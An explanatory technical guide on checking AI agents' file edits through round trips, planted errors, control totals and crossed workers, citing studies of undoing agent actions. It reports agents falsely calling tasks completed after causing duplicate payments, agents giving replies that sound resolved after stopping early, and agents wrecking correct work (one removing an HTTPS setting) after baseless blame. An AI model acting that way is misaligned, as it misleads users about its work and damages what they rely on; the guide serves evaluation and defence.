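Software developers already use round trips to test database migrations. A migration is a script that changes a database's structure, for example by adding a column. It usually comes with a second script that reverses the change. Developers call these the upgrade and the downgrade.

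The test in *alembic quickstart*, a guide to testing with the Python migration tool Alembic, runs an upgrade, a downgrade and another upgrade for every migration. The second upgrade can expose things the downgrade left behind. Suppose an upgrade adds a category column and creates a data type that lists the permitted categories. Alembic doesn't delete that type when the downgrade removes the column, so the developer has to. If the developer forgets, the second upgrade fails because the type already exists.

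Testers could apply the extra step to agent work by having a fresh session split the restored ledger again. They would then compare the two sets of category files. If the hotel is under food in one set and under travel in the other, at least one split is wrong. The comparison would miss a mistake that the agent makes both times.

Migration tests can also pass when data is lost. Suppose the four-entry ledger is in a database, and an upgrade drops the category column. The downgrade adds the column back, which produces this table.

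| Date | Expense | Amount | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Train tickets | $84 | |
| 5 March | Workshop lunch | $62 | |
| 9 March | Laptop charger | $35 | |
| 12 March | Hotel | $210 | |

The table has the same four columns and four rows as before, but all the categories are gone. A test that compares only the structure will still pass. pytest-alembic's *Experimental Tests* include one called `downgrade_leaves_no_trace`, which uses Alembic to compare the database's structure with the program's data model before the upgrade and again after the downgrade. The two states have to match only "as far as alembic (autogenerate) is concerned", and that comparison doesn't cover the stored rows. The example in alembic-verify's *Using unittest* runs every migration up and down on a new, empty database, which has no categories that could be lost.

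To catch the loss, the developer has to fill the test database with rows and compare them right after the downgrade. A comparison after the second upgrade would miss it, because that upgrade removes the category column again and the database then matches its state after the first upgrade, whether or not the categories survived the downgrade. An agent's restored spreadsheet needs its cells checked too, since it can have every heading in place above empty cells.

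### Actions outside the file

A hypothetical agent that prepares budgets might also email them to managers, pay an invoice or publish an event (an automatic message that other programs act on). Merging the category files does not recall the emails. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's context and the outside world. Developers can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but they can reverse only some changes to the outside world. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) sorts the effects of an agent's actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible.

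| Action | Possible response | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Move a file to another folder | Move it back | Nothing, unless somebody looked for it in the meantime |
| Charge a card $84 | Refund $84 | Two entries on the customer's statement, and perhaps a bank fee |
| Email a wrong budget | Email a correction | A manager who has read, and may have acted on, the wrong figures |
| Publish an event | Publish a cancellation | Whatever other programs did before the cancellation |

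*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Some of these just restore the agent's own stored facts, and mechanisms for undoing a payment or a deletion are even rarer.

### Compensating transactions

A refund is a compensating transaction, a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed building long jobs, which they called sagas, out of short steps $T_i$, each with its own compensation $C_i$. If the fourth step fails, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

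$$T_1,\; T_2,\; T_3,\; C_3,\; C_2,\; C_1.$$

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents. For instance, if an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, it should cancel the first two. Cancelling the flight requires the confirmation number from the booking, so the paper's system logs every action and works out the cancellations from the log. *SagaLLM* (2025), an earlier system for teams of agents, also stores the inputs and outputs of each step for this purpose.

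In one test, the agent had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed. The agent passed if it cancelled the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC passed two of three runs, SagaLLM passed one, and two ordinary agents passed none. With the stronger GPT-5.4, all four failed every run. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but the stronger model did not solve the problem.

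Compensation can also cause damage. In another test, Perera and colleagues removed SagaLLM's limits on tokens and planning rounds, and it carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. In a live system, each of those would have been another action on someone's bookings or accounts. They had repaired and partly rewritten SagaLLM's code to get it to run, so the original might behave differently.

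If RAC can't find a compensation for an action, it treats the action as having no side effects. An email has no true compensation, so a rollback could finish with the wrong budgets still in people's inboxes. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which any instruction with side effects must come with an explicit compensation, though it acknowledges that some effects have none.

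### A matching final state

A compensating action, such as a refund, can make the final state look right when the history was wrong. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) notes that "a refunded double charge was still charged". Suppose a customer owes $84, and the agent charges the card twice and then refunds one charge. The balance is correct, but the extra charge may have overdrawn the customer's bank account for a day.

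Li's benchmark therefore counts both the number of times an action took place, $x$, and the number of those effects that still stand at the end, $\ell$. If the user wanted one charge, a check of the final state requires only $\ell = 1$, while Li also requires $x \le 1$. The refunded double charge has $\ell = 1$ and $x = 2$, so it passes the final-state check but fails Li's. A round-trip check has the same weakness as the final-state check. If the agent charges the card and the inverse edit refunds it, the balance returns to its starting point and doesn't show that money moved.

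Wang and Qi found a similar gap when they measured the effects of their changed instructions before anyone reversed them. Each of three changes altered the agent's result on 24% to 28% of 50 tasks, while two runs of the unchanged agent differed on 8%. Across the three changes, 20 results went from success to failure and 18 from failure to success, so the average success rate barely moved. Restoring the old instructions would not have helped customers the agent had already served badly.

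### Repeating an action by accident

Many duplicate actions start with a lost reply. The agent sends a payment, the bank carries it out, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent can't tell this apart from a payment that never went through, and if it tries again, it may pay the bill twice.

UndoBench simulates this in 12 business workflows, including wire transfers and subscription renewals. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of runs when nothing went wrong. When a reply was lost, they completed 46.7% of the runs they had otherwise completed. Automatic retries caused duplicates in 53.3% of trials. A restricted version of EvoUndo, the system for undoing changes to an agent's own software, recovered hardly more often than plain retrying (43.9% against 42.8%) because it could not check whether the outside service had acted.

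In tests of two newer models with automatic retries, the agents recovered 78% of the time if the connection failed before the service acted, but only 21% of the time if it failed afterwards. In four workflows where the failure came partway through a change, automatic retries never succeeded.

Li reports much better results. Six leading models of 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated an action after a lost reply in only 0.5% of runs. This is probably mainly because the models decided whether to retry, and they could first check whether the action had gone through, which they usually did. In Sah and colleagues' experiments with plain retries, the software repeated the request automatically. When Li added automatic retries, the share of runs with every action done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

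Checking for a payment before retrying doesn't help if the original request is still on its way. The agent finds no payment and sends a second request, and then both arrive. The six models caused duplicates in 56% of these runs, and in 74% of runs where the network delivered one request twice. Across all the models in the main experiment, agents that had caused a duplicate still reported the task as completed 90% of the time, so their reports usually wouldn't alert the user, and neither would a comparison of files.

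The best remedy in both studies was an idempotency key, a unique code that the agent attaches to a request so the service ignores repeats with the same code. Offering keys for every action cut duplicates from 28% to 4% in Li's tests. In UndoBench, the same change raised recovery from 33% to 97% and eliminated duplicates. But the service has to support the keys, and a user who delegates the work usually can't arrange that.

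### Delegated tasks that are unsafe to repeat

Keys are harder to use for a whole delegated task than for a single payment, because the agent chooses its actions as it works. A developer can't attach a key to each action in advance, and a second attempt may involve different actions. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) studied 147 incidents on a platform where agents write, test and repair software.

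In one incident, a log of published events was kept outside the agents' workspace so that routine clean-ups would not erase it. Over four hours, six runs of the same check left 21 events in the log. A test that should have found one event found three, so it failed a component that was working correctly. Restoring the workspace would not have removed the leftover events, because the log was outside it. The platform's rollback also did not undo database writes, software installations or paid calls to AI models.

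Shaikh and colleagues diagnosed failures on a single platform they had built, so the study can't show how common such incidents are elsewhere. They propose a ledger of completed effects that would let a repeated task skip what it had already done, but they have not built it.

Rollback by replay can cause the same trouble. *Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent* (2025) resets the environment and reruns the agent's earlier actions up to the mistake. This is safe in a simulator, but in an office it would send the earlier emails again. According to Li, AgentRewind avoids this by treating outside calls as irreversible and taking their results from its log.

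An inverse session is also a delegated task, so rerunning it after a failed check is harmless only if it can change nothing except the copies. For example, if saving a merged ledger automatically notifies the auditor, each rerun sends another notice. The tester should therefore cut the session off from the network, apart from its connection to the model, and remove any passwords or payment details.

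When a job includes both file edits and outside actions such as emails and payments, the agent can prepare the outside actions as drafts while the tester checks the files. A person can still read, correct or delete a draft. Once the agent has sent an email or payment, the tester has to check the mail server's or bank's records directly, because an inverse edit cannot replace that check.

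## Measuring what the check catches and adding direct checks

In the earlier example of 1,000 edits, the share of faults erased by the return step was a guess of 30%, and the result depended heavily on it. A tester can measure this share by putting known errors into correct edited files, running the inverse edit on each, and counting the alarms.

### Planting errors

Software testers have measured their tests this way for about half a century. In mutation testing, they make many copies of a program, each with one small fault, and count how many of these copies, or mutants, the tests reject. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026), a study of mutants written by language models, leaves out mutants that don't compile and those that duplicate the original or each other:

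$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants that the tests reject}}{\text{distinct mutants that compile}}.$$

Planted ledger errors need similar sorting. A category file that no longer opens will raise an alarm whatever else is wrong with it, and swapping two identical train fares doesn't create an error.

The tester must first prepare some correctly edited files, by hand or with a program. Round trips are meant to avoid this work, but the tester does it only once, for a small sample, instead of for every delivery. Suppose the tester prepares 60 correctly split ledgers, plants one error in a copy of each, and has fresh sessions merge the copies by date. The results might look like this:

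| Planted error | Number planted | Number caught |
|---|---|---|
| Entry deleted | 15 | 15 |
| Amount changed | 15 | 14 |
| Description changed | 15 | 13 |
| Entry moved to the wrong category file | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 42 |

The check caught 70% of the errors. The Wilson interval, a standard way to show the uncertainty in a percentage, is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

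where $\hat{p}$ is the share caught, $n$ is the number planted, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 42 out of 60, it runs from about 57% to 80%. Catching the same share of 240 errors would narrow it to between 64% and 75%.

The breakdown by kind is more useful than the total. The check caught 42 of the 45 other errors but none of the misfiled entries, so its performance on real work depends on which errors the agent tends to make. If kind $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the agent's real errors and the check catches a share $d_k$ of that kind, the overall detection rate is

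$$d = \sum_k w_k d_k.$$

If 10% of the agent's errors are misfiled entries, the check catches about 84% of its errors. If 60% are, it catches 37%.

The tester can also plant harmless changes to see whether the score reflects how serious an error is. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, planted five kinds of minor error and three kinds of critical error in translations of COVID-19 material. A model then answered the same questions from the English source and from the back-translation. The average match between the two sets of answers was 0.815 for spelling mistakes and 0.496 for changes of meaning. A tester could ask similar questions about an edited ledger, such as how much the charity spent on travel.

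### Alarms on correct files

The tester also has to run the correct files. If merging sometimes loses an entry, it will do so with misfiled ledgers too, and the tester may think the check has found the misfiling. Subtracting the alarms on the correct versions removes this effect. Let $a$ be 1 for an alarm and 0 for a pass, $t_i$ a correct edited file, and $t'_i$ the same file with a planted error:

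$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[a(t'_i) - a(t_i)\right].$$

If 6 of the 60 correct ledgers raise an alarm, $\Delta$ is $(42 - 6)/60$, or 0.60.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how much this correction can matter. Mohammadi planted single faults in correct runs of a simulated customer-support agent, such as a refund without an eligibility check. Four categories of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged, so an AI judge that read only the customer's request and that reply could not detect them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the category, but it flagged the matching clean runs equally often, so $\Delta$ was zero. A smaller judge flagged 99% of all faults by flagging 397 of the 400 runs.

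A few clean files are not enough to show that false alarms are rare. Another judge in the study checked every step and raised no alarms on 100 clean runs, but the upper end of the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate was 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, only 55% of its alarms would be real.

Testers also have to vary the errors they plant, because they learn much less from 15 copies of one error than from 15 different errors. One fault type in the study was an invented promise at the end of the reply. The step-by-step judge caught one wording, an apology with a voucher, all eight times, but caught the other three wordings only once in 42 attempts.

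Even varied planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. Mohammadi had a model run the support desk for 60 cases, and the only fault a rule-based checker found was that the agent stopped too early in 13 of them. The step-by-step judge flagged six of these 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops. The seven it missed ended with replies that sounded as if the agent had resolved the case, and none of the planted early stops ended that way. A tester who has records of an agent's past mistakes should therefore base planted errors on them.

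The measurement can also go out of date when the software changes. Mohammadi reran the judge that read only the request and reply, using the same model and input text but a newer version of the program that runs the model. The judge then flagged only 20% to 26% of the faults in the same four categories.

### Rates from translation

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often round trips by file-editing agents detect planted errors. The closest large measurement is in *INVAR-Agri*, the study of machinery manuals, which planted 5,332 errors in translations into 24 languages and had a small language model translate the text back into English. The table shows how often the error was still in the English, before and after the researcher trained the model on other manuals from the same manufacturer.

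| Planted error | General model | After training on similar manuals |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 97% | 93% |
| Changed unit | 100% | 88% |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 70% | 60% |
| Removed negation | 85% | 66% |
| "Must" weakened to "should" or "may" | 94% | 30% |
| All five kinds | 87% | 67% |

(The study also removed conditions such as "after cleaning", but its automatic scoring of those errors was unreliable.)

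The trained model usually restored the original "must". In one case, the Estonian manual had "used oil *should* be collected", which became "*must* be collected" in the back-translation. Many training examples had "must" in English where the other language used a plain imperative, so the model learned to write "must" regardless of the wording in the translation. After this training, the model scored better on standard measures of translation quality but was worse at revealing errors.

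A company could have the same problem if it uses a model trained on its own contracts for the inverse edit. The model might turn a faulty clause back into the company's usual wording, and the check would pass. A general model is probably safer for the inverse edit, although the one in this study also lost some errors.

The percentages in the table are also optimistic because the scoring rule checked for a known error. They measure how often that error was still present after the return, but a comparator or human reader could still overlook it. Ki and colleagues expected a good translation system to be unlikely to mask errors. In the manuals, whether a system masks an error seems to depend on the kind of error and on what the system has learned.

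The researcher also tested a direct check by training the same small model to read the English and the translation together and report differences. It caught 91% of planted errors and raised alerts on only 3% of unmodified text. But when the researcher read 20 of its alerts on real Finnish text, only one pointed to a real difference. Most of the others came from ordinary Finnish ways of expressing an obligation or a prohibition. A check that catches most planted errors can therefore still produce mostly false alerts on real work.

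### Finding the faulty step with two pairs of workers

To find out whether the forward or the inverse edit caused an alarm, the tester can have two workers, A and B, each make the forward edit, and two others, C and D, each undo both results. This produces four round trips. The workers can be different models or fresh sessions of the same model.

| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| A's file fails with both C and D, and B's passes with both | A's forward edit |
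| Both files fail with C and pass with D | C's inverse edits |
| Only one of the four fails | A slip in that return session |
| All four fail | The instructions, the comparator, or a mistake that A and B share |
| All four pass | No visible fault |

These are only likely causes. If A's file fails with C and passes with D, C may have made a mistake, but D may also have repaired a real error in A's file. When all four combinations fail, the tester can give C and D a small edited file that is known to be correct. If they restore the original from it, the forward edits are more likely to be at fault.

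Crossing the workers takes six sessions instead of two, so it makes more sense after an alarm than as a routine check. It also gives the tester two versions of the edited file to compare. Suppose A and B each misfile 12 of 300 entries at random. On average, about half an entry ($12 \times 12 / 300 = 0.48$) will be wrong in both versions, so comparing them reveals nearly all the misfiled entries, even though merging by date hides them.

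This doesn't work for mistakes that the workers share. If the charity's policy counts hotel breakfasts as food but both forward workers file them under travel, the two versions agree and the merged ledgers match the original. If all four workers use the same wrong exchange rate of 0.95, every round trip passes. Using models from different companies may reduce shared mistakes, but those models learn from much of the same text. To expose a shared mistake, the tester needs information from outside the models, such as the charity's written policy or the bank's exchange rate.

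### Checking the edited file itself

A direct check tests whether the agent made the requested change and left everything else alone. Wu and Wu test these separately in OfficeEditBench, a September 2026 benchmark of 170 tasks with spreadsheets, presentations and documents. If $g_i$ is a test for a required change and $h_j$ reads some protected content, the edited file $t$ passes only if

$$g_i(t) = 1 \text{ for every } i, \qquad h_j(t) = h_j(s) \text{ for every } j.$$

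Tests for protected content use the original $s$, as a round trip does, but tests for required changes need somebody to specify what the result should be.

In the 50 easy tasks, each a small change to one file, the coding agent Codex made every required change but passed only 42 tasks in full. The other eight were the spreadsheets mentioned earlier, in which a hidden worksheet had become visible. A user who checked only the requested cells would have missed this. A round trip might reveal it, but only if the comparator checks worksheet settings, because an instruction to restore the old cell values doesn't include hiding the worksheet again.

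The results on the 70 medium tasks show why both kinds of test matter. WorkBuddy, another agent product, failed 33 of them. Eight had faults only in protected content, 11 only in the required changes, and 14 in both. In one file, the displayed numbers were right, but one no longer updated when the source data changed because, according to the person who ran the tests, the agent had replaced an AVERAGE formula with a constant.

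Another task was to redefine a late flight as one delayed by 15 minutes or more. WorkBuddy changed the rule but left a flight with a 15-minute delay labelled as on time in two places. A round trip would probably miss this error, because the inverse edit would restore the old rule and the two untouched labels would already match the original.

All three agents scored zero on the 50 hard tasks, each of which involves a spreadsheet, a presentation and a document. The agents delivered valid files on 46, 50 and 49 of these tasks, so checking that the files open would have caught almost none of the failures. Every delivery failed at least one test for required changes, so unwanted changes alone don't explain the zero scores.

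Wu and Wu warn that a file that fails their verifier may still be usable. Its tests may reject valid alternatives, such as the unrounded electricity figure described earlier or a note with different wording. The verifier accepted all 50 correct reference files for the easy tasks and rejected all 50 unchanged originals, but the references and the tests may share assumptions. No independent reviewers have compared its verdicts with their own. The hard tasks also reuse four sets of source files, and the agents did not run under matched conditions, so the results are a poor basis for ranking the agents.

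Writing such tests takes a lot of work. The stored results for a hard task contain between 34 and 63 checks, which would be excessive for a file that an agent edits once. An AI judge takes less preparation, but its results depend on its instructions. When Mohammadi showed a judge every step and told it to check each one, it caught all the faults that left the reply unchanged. When the same judge saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, $\Delta$ for those faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69. A tester should therefore give the judge a list of required changes and protected content, rather than just ask whether the file looks right.

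### Counts, totals and permitted differences

Some direct checks need only a few lines of code. A record count checks that the category files together contain as many entries as the original ledger. A control total checks that their amounts add up to the ledger's total. The four-entry ledger totals $391, so the three files should too. If the agent should convert the amounts to euros at 0.92, the new total should be €359.72. An agent that uses 0.95 instead gets €371.45, so the control total shows the error without a round trip.

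The comparison has to allow for rounding. Rounding each amount to the nearest cent can shift it by up to half a cent, so the total for 300 entries may be off by as much as €1.50. A larger difference needs another explanation.

The next table compares these checks on three errors from the ledger examples. For the category totals, we assume that the original ledger has a category column.

| Check | Missing entry | Misfiled entry | Wrong exchange rate |
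|---|---|---|---|
| Number of entries | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Overall total, using the known rate | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Total for each category, using the known rate | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Round trip that merges by date | Usually caught | Missed | Caught if the inverse instruction gives the rate |

Totals miss errors that offset one another. If the agent swaps the amounts for the train tickets and the hotel, the overall total and the travel total are still correct. A round trip would probably catch the swap, because the restored entries would have the wrong amounts.

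If the ledger has no category column, the agent has to judge where each payment belongs, and the tester has no category totals to compare. A person can instead check a random sample of entries. If 12 of 300 entries are in the wrong file, a sample of 30 has a 72% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 60 has a 93% chance.

For a small edit to a large file, the best quick check is to list every difference outside the region the agent was allowed to change. When the user asks for new payment terms in a contract, everything outside the payment clause should match the original exactly. This check doesn't cover the clause itself, where the agent might have written "14 days where practicable", but one clause is short enough to read. The check doesn't help when the task is to split a ledger, because the permitted region is the whole file. The tester also has to include in the region every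 place that needs to change. In the flight-delay task, if the region had contained only the rule, the check would have flagged the necessary corrections to the labels.

Simple rules can raise many false alarms if they treat formatting as content. A program in *INVAR-Agri* that compared numbers and units caught every planted number and unit error, but it also flagged 38% of harmless rewrites, including every one that added a thousands separator. Converting numbers and units to a common format before comparing them would prevent many of these alarms.

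### Which checks to combine

A second check is most useful when it catches errors that the first one misses. The study of Pali translations, *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, also tested a score based mainly on how novel the source text was. With the same number of flags, this score caught 147 major errors and back-translation caught 139, but both caught 128 of the same errors. Together they caught 158 of about 207, or 76%, compared with the roughly 90% they would have caught if their misses had been independent. The researchers deliberately included many risky passages, so these rates apply only to their sample.

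In the machinery manuals, the two direct checks complemented each other better. The trained checker caught 62% of unit errors, while the simple program caught all of them. Among planted errors other than removed conditions, the checker alone caught 90% and the two checks together caught 97%. Combining them also raised false alarms from 13% to 39% of harmless edits.

Repeating the same check adds less. Taking a majority vote of three runs of Mohammadi's step-by-step judge raised the time per case from 10.4 to 30.2 seconds but didn't measurably improve detection. The vote missed 42 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases none of the three runs had raised an alarm.

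### Why an alarm should start an investigation

If each alarm goes straight back to the agent with an instruction to fix the problem, the agent may believe a false alarm and damage correct work. In the earlier example of 1,000 edits, about 43 of the 74 alarms were false.

In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 365 tasks. Each agent began with correct work, or completed some, and then received a message that falsely blamed the work for a later problem without saying what to change. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged the work in 12.5% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2%, and MiniMax M2.7 in 60.1%. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol removed a website's security certificate setting even though it had recognised that no replacement existed and that the site's encrypted connection (HTTPS) would stop working.

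The stronger models often found the evidence that supported the original work but changed the work anyway. Even when agents had just checked the work themselves, they defended it on the basis of evidence about 7 percentage points less often than they defended earlier work that came with saved records.

If the models responded to a false round-trip alarm as they did to these accusations, automatic repair would damage between 5 and 26 of the 43 intact files. The real number could be lower, because Mao and colleagues designed the accusations so that the agent had no way to check them, whereas a tester can usually open the edited ledger and look for the missing entry.

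Two safeguards from the study would suit round-trip alarms. One, a written rule, required the agent to present new evidence that others could check before it reversed or deleted verified work. The other blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed the action again. In tests with two models, the rule reduced the share of runs with damage from 41.9% to 13.2%, and the block to 11.9%. A version of the block that applied only when the agent seemed to be accepting blame without evidence reduced it to 10.8%.

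### A combined procedure

The steps below start with the cheapest checks, so the tester pays for model sessions only if the file passes them.

1. Before the agent starts, save the original and write down the facts that the result must satisfy, such as the number of entries, the totals, the exchange rate and the parts of the file that may change.
2. When the agent delivers the edited file, run the counts, the totals and the comparison outside the permitted region. These need no model, so they cost almost nothing to repeat.
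3. Check that the agent made each requested change. A person can read a small edit in full or sample a large one. An AI judge can help, and costs less than half a cent per file at the price that Laban and colleagues give for GPT 5.4.
4. Run the round trip on a copy, with all known values in the inverse instruction. This takes one more model session, and it can find damaged content that the totals miss, such as swapped amounts or altered descriptions.
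5. If any check raises an alarm, hold the delivery and keep every file. Look for the reported fault in the edited file before asking an agent to change anything. If the alarm says that the laptop charger is missing, searching the category files for it takes seconds.
6. If the charger is there and correct, look for a slip in the return step, an unclear inverse instruction or a comparator fault. Rerun the inverse edit, and use crossed workers if the cause is still unclear.
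7. If the charger is missing, show the agent the original entry and ask it to add only that entry to a copy of the equipment file. Then repeat steps 2 to 4 on the repaired copy.
8. Record whether each alarm was real, along with any fault that somebody finds after a pass. These records give the tester realistic errors to plant in the next round of measurements.
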